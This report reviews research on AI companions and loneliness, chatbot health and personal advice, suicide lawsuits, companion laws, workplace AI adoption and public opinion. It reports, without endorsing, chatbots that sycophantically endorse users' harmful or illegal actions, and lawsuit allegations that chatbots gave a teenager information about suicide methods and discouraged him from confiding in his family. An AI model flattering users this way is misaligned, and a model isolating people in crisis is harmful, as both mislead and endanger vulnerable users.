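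Some surveys give much higher figures. In Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), four in five British people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, but only two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. Roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion in a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families. Other research found that 12% turn to chatbots for personal support. The three-quarters figure includes teenagers who tried a chatbot character just once, and they may have done so for entertainment.

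Fewer people use AI as a substitute for other people. About a third of the teenagers in the Common Sense survey had discussed something important with an AI companion instead of a person, according to The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025). Eight in ten still spent much more time with friends than with AI companions.

### Do companions make people lonely?

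In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot for company, or time with a chatbot may crowd out time with friends. Something else could also cause both. A teenager who feels unsafe at home, for example, may be lonelier and have nobody else to confide in. Gallup found that safety at home, family finances and the relationship with a parent or carer were the factors most strongly linked to how young people rated their lives. Gallup said its data couldn't show which explanation was right.

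Following the same people over time helps to show which change came first. *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), a summary of research published by an app maker, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. The study found that lonelier people went on to use chatbots more for company, and that people who used them more went on to become lonelier. Each may therefore partly cause the other, although an event such as a divorce could still cause both.

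Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with chatbots had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The link was weak. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which was associated with only about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being.

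The order of events is also uncertain because the researchers measured time with people only in the second survey. Some users may have turned to a chatbot after their social life had shrunk. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, to speak with a chatbot that had a neutral voice or to speak with one that had a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured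 loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

On average, participants were very slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised slightly less. Because every group used ChatGPT, neither change can be attributed to it, and a holiday or a change of season could have produced the same result.

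People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Time spent was most strongly linked to dependence. Voice users were somewhat less lonely than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users.

These findings about heavy use are correlational, although they come from a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or speak, but let them decide how long to continue after five minutes. Someone having a bad month might well talk for longer. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion.

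### Trials with other comparisons

Three other trials tested more directly whether chatbots, or certain kinds of chatbot, change people's social lives. The smallest, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that agreed with users, stayed neutral or challenged them, and included a group without AI. Kirk and colleagues varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend.

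| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 for three weeks | Replika or word games | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks | Friendlier or colder chatbots | More attachment to friendlier ones, no difference in emotional or social health |
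| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 for three weeks | Agreeable or neutral chatbots | Slightly less satisfaction with real-life social contact |

The Replika trial had only about 90 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

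Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal calculations of Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, to make five versions that differed in friendliness. The friendliest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the coldest stayed formal. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. At first they rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four points. The gap in attachment grew, however. People with friendlier versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in seeking AI companionship.

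Their emotional health was no different. The trial was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations, which makes it much stronger evidence than the Replika result. But everyone in it talked to a chatbot, so it tested the effect of a chatbot's manner, not of companionship as a whole.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that over three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot spent just as much time with others as people with the neutral one, but rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70. The agreeable chatbot may have made conversations with friends seem a little less rewarding.

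Benefits are easier to find over shorter periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely, on average, after a session than before it. Loneliness also fell during the week among people who had no chatbot, perhaps because the researchers' daily questions felt like someone checking on them. These results don't contradict the longer trials, because a person can feel better after every conversation without being any less lonely a month later.

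### Personal advice

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily. In a study published in *Science*, chatbots often endorsed what people had done in personal disputes, even when it was harmful or illegal (Stanford University, 2026). Users who got agreeable answers became surer they were right and less empathetic, but still preferred such answers. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try their three chatbots, 55% chose the agreeable one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that trains its model on users' immediate preferences may therefore make it a worse adviser.

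People often act on advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75% said they had followed its suggestions. The figure was still 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. But participants' well-being had improved no more than that of people who had chatted to the model about everyday interests. One conversation may not be enough to improve someone's well-being, whether the advice comes from AI or a person.

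### Health questions

As it was launching a health feature, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, including diet and exercise. That was over a quarter of its users at the time. In the United States, up to a quarter of adults, or as many as half of chatbot users, use chatbots for medical advice, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

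Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help people assess symptoms, in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults written cases, such as a young man who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used their normal sources, usually a search engine.

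| Who judged the case | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using their normal sources did better than the chatbot users at naming a condition and about as well at choosing what to do. The chatbot users didn't benefit from the models' knowledge because they left out important symptoms and often picked the wrong condition when a model suggested several. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described nearly the same signs of a brain haemorrhage, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

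All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. A chatbot that asks better questions might close the gap, but greater medical knowledge alone would not, because these models already recognised almost every case when given the full description. The participants were also acting out a case, and someone in real pain may describe their symptoms more fully, or may panic and leave things out.

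People may not notice when an AI's medical answer is poor. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues compared how people judged medical answers from doctors and from AI. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* reported that participants trusted the AI answers too much.

### When no clinician is available

The best argument for health chatbots is that many people would otherwise get no help, or would have to wait for a clinic to open. OpenAI says seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. A fair test for those users would compare a chatbot with waiting or guessing, but the Oxford trial compared it with searching the web.

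The evidence is better for chatbots designed for treatment than for general ones. In a study published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a generative chatbot trained for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the Therabot conversations, which doesn't happen when people confide in ChatGPT. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) also describes reductions in depression and distress from clinical chatbots, but says the long-term effects are uncertain.

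Chatbots could also make care more equal by offering everyone the same patience at the same price, but their advice can vary with how the patient is described. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models the same emergency cases, changing only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. For some groups, including gay and transgender patients, they suggested mental health assessments far more often than doctors thought necessary.

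### Suicide and the lawsuits

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups may overlap. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates could change as its methods improved.

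The numbers don't show that ChatGPT causes crises. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so many people in danger will write to any service with hundreds of millions of users. Because so many do, how ChatGPT replies to them matters a great deal.

Several families have sued AI companies over deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and failed to respond properly when he spoke of killing himself. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused Sewell's death.

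The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he bypassed its safety measures. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

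Chat records in these cases can show what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened without it. Suicide usually has several causes, and someone already in crisis may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. A court could still find that a company sold an unsafe product or ignored warnings, but that would not show how often chatbots make people suicidal.

### Age limits and companion laws

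OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, with stricter limits for those who seem to be under 18. Such estimates will miss some teenagers and restrict some adults, who then have to prove their age.

OpenAI also retrained its models. It said that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 responded as intended 91% of the time on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. This is evidence that replies improved, but OpenAI wrote the test, and the test doesn't show whether fewer users came to harm.

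People can become upset when a company changes their AI companion. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company brought the model back for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. California requires the same reminder, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users a company knows are children. It also lets people who have been harmed sue. Illinois has banned companies from offering AI as therapy since August 2025. Australian rules that took effect in March 2026 require companion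 services to keep children away from sexual and self-harm material.

There is little evidence yet on whether these laws work. The three-hour reminder will affect only the longest sessions. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT, but their heaviest participant spent 28 minutes a day, and four times that is still under two hours. Crisis referrals could reach more people. From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how many referrals they have made, but the reports will not show how many people went on to get help.

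## How institutions and public opinion have kept up

In May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but most executives report that it has not changed productivity or staffing at their firms. Even as use has grown, four in ten American adults expect AI to harm society, and about two-thirds think it is advancing too fast.

### Four stages at different speeds

The best-known explanation for slow economic effects is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton University researchers Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that AI will transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. In their account, researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, people start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. The table follows Narayanan's talk on the essay, which has the same title.

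| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Tests of what a model can do | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Products | A program that helps people write code | Trials of whether professionals work better with it | Models that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys of use | Learning what the product is good for, and safety |
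| Adaptation | Services tailored closely to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and social norms |

AI tools that do well in testing can still fail in use. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect cases that doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes are this serious.

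Products also have to fail in real conditions before their makers can fix them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in conversation with Narayanan, summarised his view that this takes time and that people may not want products tested on them. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of such testing.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they would expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities kept growing rapidly.

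### Many users, few working hours

Narayanan and Kapoor drew their main evidence from a widely reported survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. They pointed out that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Bick and colleagues, who ran the survey, now put the range at 1% to 7%, using data from late 2024.

At that time, 10% of workers used AI every workday and another 17% used it on some days. If everyone worked eight hours a day, and the daily users spent an hour a day with AI and the others an hour on two days a week, AI would have assisted about 2% of all working hours, even though more than a quarter of workers had used it that week.

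Workers reported saving time equal to 1.4% of all working hours, or about 34 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. Each hour of AI use would have saved about 12 minutes if workers used AI for 7% of their hours, or 84 minutes if they used it for only 1%. It is unclear from the survey which is closer, and people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

Among people who use AI at work, the average time spent with it each week has stayed flat since November 2024, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). AI's share of working hours has therefore probably grown about as fast as the number of users. If that number had risen by half, for example, the estimated share would have gone from between 1% and 7% to between 1.5% and 10.5%. Experienced users may still have increased their time with AI, if newcomers who use it lightly have pulled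 the average down.

### Electricity in factories

Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, too. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Machines had to stand near a shaft, regardless of the order in which the work was done. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else the same, so they gained little.

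The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of production. Factories then needed different buildings. They also needed workers with more freedom to make decisions, which changed how firms hired and trained people. Firms had to find the best arrangement by trial and error, industry by industry, because they couldn't work it out from the motor's specifications.

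An office that uses a chatbot to write the same weekly report faster is like an early electrified factory that replaced its steam engine with a single large motor and kept its old layout. The office might gain more by dropping the report if nobody needs it. Changing software, however, costs far less than replacing a factory building, so reorganising around AI could take much less than the 40 years it took factories to reorganise around electricity.

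### Different habits in the same job

To measure how far AI has spread within jobs, Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with.

AI use ranged from 87% among computer and information research scientists to 5% among animal caretakers. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only about one in six. Among individual tasks, the highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

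People doing nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI, even though most of them have access to the same products. Predictions based on what AI can do explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the prediction. Clerical workers use AI less than these predictions suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Only 8% of receptionists and information clerks use it.

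Experience may gradually narrow these differences. People who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, and those whose main tasks suit AI are more likely to try it on other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, after which each new use is easier. But people who stay with AI may have been more enthusiastic from the start.

Gallup's surveys also suggest that use at work is broad but mostly light. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a separate Gallup study in which 28% used it at least weekly. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

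A small group of workers gets most of the time savings from AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the time saved.

Those answers imply an average saving of at least 58 minutes a week across all workers, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week, well above the 1.4% that Bick and colleagues found for late 2024. Some of the difference may be real growth, but the surveys used different questions and samples. The people who gain most also tend to have better jobs already, as *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reported for AI users generally. Giving everyone else the same software might therefore not produce the same savings.

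### What has changed inside firms

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from AI use in producing goods and services to its use in any business function. This raised the result to about 18%, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

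On the new question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Larger firms use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) calculates a rate of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees. A year earlier, a widely shared chart of the same survey had appeared to show large firms losing interest. Since February 2026, use has risen steadily in firms of every size.

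Health care is regulated and mistakes there can kill, yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses use AI, more than the average for all businesses. That is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but a clinic counts as a user even if it uses AI only to schedule appointments. They made a similar point about a survey in which most American doctors used AI. Many used it to transcribe notes, while only 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

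Other counts of business use are much higher. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, and they may not be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, based on answers from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

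The surveys find little effect on firms so far, however they count users. Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Two-thirds regularly used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. In a survey that the consultancy McKinsey published in August 2026, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

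The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% reported no change, and two years later 95.7% did. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. These percentages probably cover only firms that use AI, since only about 5% of all firms used it in the first winter. Firms may not know what they would have done without AI, particularly if they hired fewer people.

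Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect larger effects soon. They predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, or less than half a percentage point a year, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. On balance, only 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

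### The case for faster change

A factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install it, but when OpenAI improves its model, more than a billion people can use the new one in the same app. They have already signed up, learned to write requests and found some uses for it, so OpenAI doesn't have to win them over again.

The productivity formula in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* makes this argument more precise. It multiplies each task's share of all work by the share of workers who use AI for that task and by their productivity gain when they do, then adds up the results. Suppose that preparing reports is 5% of all work, that 60% of the people who do it use AI and that AI makes them 25% more productive. Overall productivity would rise by 0.75%. If a new model doubled these users' gain to 50%, the overall increase would be 1.5%, even if the number of users stayed the same.

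ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, are a good test of how much a second adoption matters. Nearly a year after OpenAI released the first one, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since people were ignoring a large improvement they could have selected from a menu. But use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, and the improvement reached people without any change in their habits.

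AI revenue and the use of AI at work have both grown faster than forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

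Forecasts of AI's abilities were even further off. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-written solution to one in September 2026. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

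Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a separate survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The survey's forecasts were fairly close on most other tests but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd also says that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

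### What each view explains badly

Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted that models would stall, so record test scores don't contradict their account. Revenue is harder to reconcile with it, since customers don't usually pay $100 billion a year for something that barely affects them. Heavy use by a minority of workers may partly explain the revenue. The amount is also small relative to the whole economy, since even if every customer were American, it would be about a third of 1% of the country's annual output.

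The account also describes companies much better than private life. A teenager can use a chatbot for homework or companionship without reorganising anything, and schools then have to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, and they argue that such social effects are unpredictable even when the technology is predictable. Criminals are another exception because, as Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026, an attacker can do harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of jobs but rejects their view of risk, partly because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers didn't foresee.

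Working habits are harder to explain for people who expect faster change. Models improved greatly between November 2024 and May 2026, but the average work user spent no more time with them. If better models were enough to change habits, the habits of people doing the same task with access to the same app should also have become more alike than they have. A better model could help a worker get much more done in the same hours, but then more executives should have noticed a change in productivity.

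Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. These objections matter for judging the dangers of AI, but they don't conflict with the evidence that firms have changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say they didn't use "normal" to mean mundane or predictable.

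### More use, little approval

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Gottfried and colleagues reported that roughly seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

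People were less pessimistic about their own lives: 31% expected AI to affect them badly, and about a quarter expected it to affect them well. This difference helps to explain why people use AI despite distrusting it. Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing letters and still fear what it will do to jobs or schools. If they alone stopped using it, they would lose the convenience and do almost nothing about the wider problem.

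Other answers in Pew's survey support the idea that convenience is one reason people use chatbots. Three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while one in twenty said they hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users feel more productive.

Built-in AI is the explanation with the best experimental support. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who lost Google's AI summaries were no less satisfied and mostly didn't notice. Many people therefore use the summaries only because Google puts them at the top of the page.

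Pressure to keep up is a plausible reason for using AI, but it is harder to test. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the high price of a computer once gave people years to get used to the idea of the internet. New AI features arrive at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them while others warn that they will fall behind. But pressure from employers can't be the main reason for use overall, because 55% of working-age Americans use generative AI outside work, compared with 45% of workers who use it on the job.

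Adults under 30 are the most likely to use a chatbot but also the most pessimistic about AI, perhaps partly because they worry about work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes signs that AI is disproportionately affecting employment among the youngest workers in exposed occupations. Pew didn't ask young people why they were pessimistic, so this explanation is a guess. Young adults' high use is evidence against the idea that Americans dislike AI mainly because they haven't tried it.

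Politics affects opinion as well. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share among Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. In 2024 the parties hardly differed on whether they trusted AI companies to develop AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans did not.

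*When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026) links much of the backlash to data centres, which companies are building faster than local governments and other institutions normally change. Nobody seems to have tested this link. One test would be to compare opinion near planned data centres with opinion in similar places without them, before and after the plans became public.

### Warmer opinion in other countries

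People in many Asian countries view AI more favourably than people in the United States and parts of Europe. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveys people online, and in poorer countries its respondents are wealthier and more urban than the general population, which probably exaggerates the contrast.

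Public opinion of AI differs between rich countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

South Korea, where public opinion of AI is warm, has also had one of the fastest recent increases in AI use, so favorable opinion may encourage adoption. But it isn't necessary, since Microsoft estimates that AI use is higher in the Netherlands, where opinion is cool, than in South Korea or the United States. Good internet access and office jobs probably matter more than public opinion.

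### Italy suspends ChatGPT

Governments have mostly made rules for AI after people began using it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) warns that the systems needed to govern and evaluate AI are falling dangerously behind. Schools are struggling too. Only 6% of American teachers say their school's AI policies are clear, according to SmarterX.

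Italy showed that a regulator could act quickly if it already had a suitable law. On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It used the EU's privacy law, which had applied since 2018. The Garante objected, among other things, that OpenAI had collected personal data to train the model without a clear legal basis, that ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. A fault had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details in March.

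OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, set out what the company would have to change, and the service returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added a clearer privacy notice and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. It had also added a screen asking Italian users to confirm that they were over 18 or had a parent's consent, though a child could still get past it by lying.

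The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky also used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with others in Europe through hourly records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways to get around the block rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Two days is too short to establish how much the programmers depended on ChatGPT, but the response shows how hard it is to withdraw an online service from people who already use it.

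Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did not conclude its full investigation until December 2024, almost 21 months after ChatGPT was suspended in the country. It fined OpenAI €15 million for using personal data without an adequate legal basis and for other failings, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue over the period, and said it would appeal. By then, ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users worldwide.

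The Garante moved faster the next time, in January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming popular around the world. It asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after sending its questions, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.
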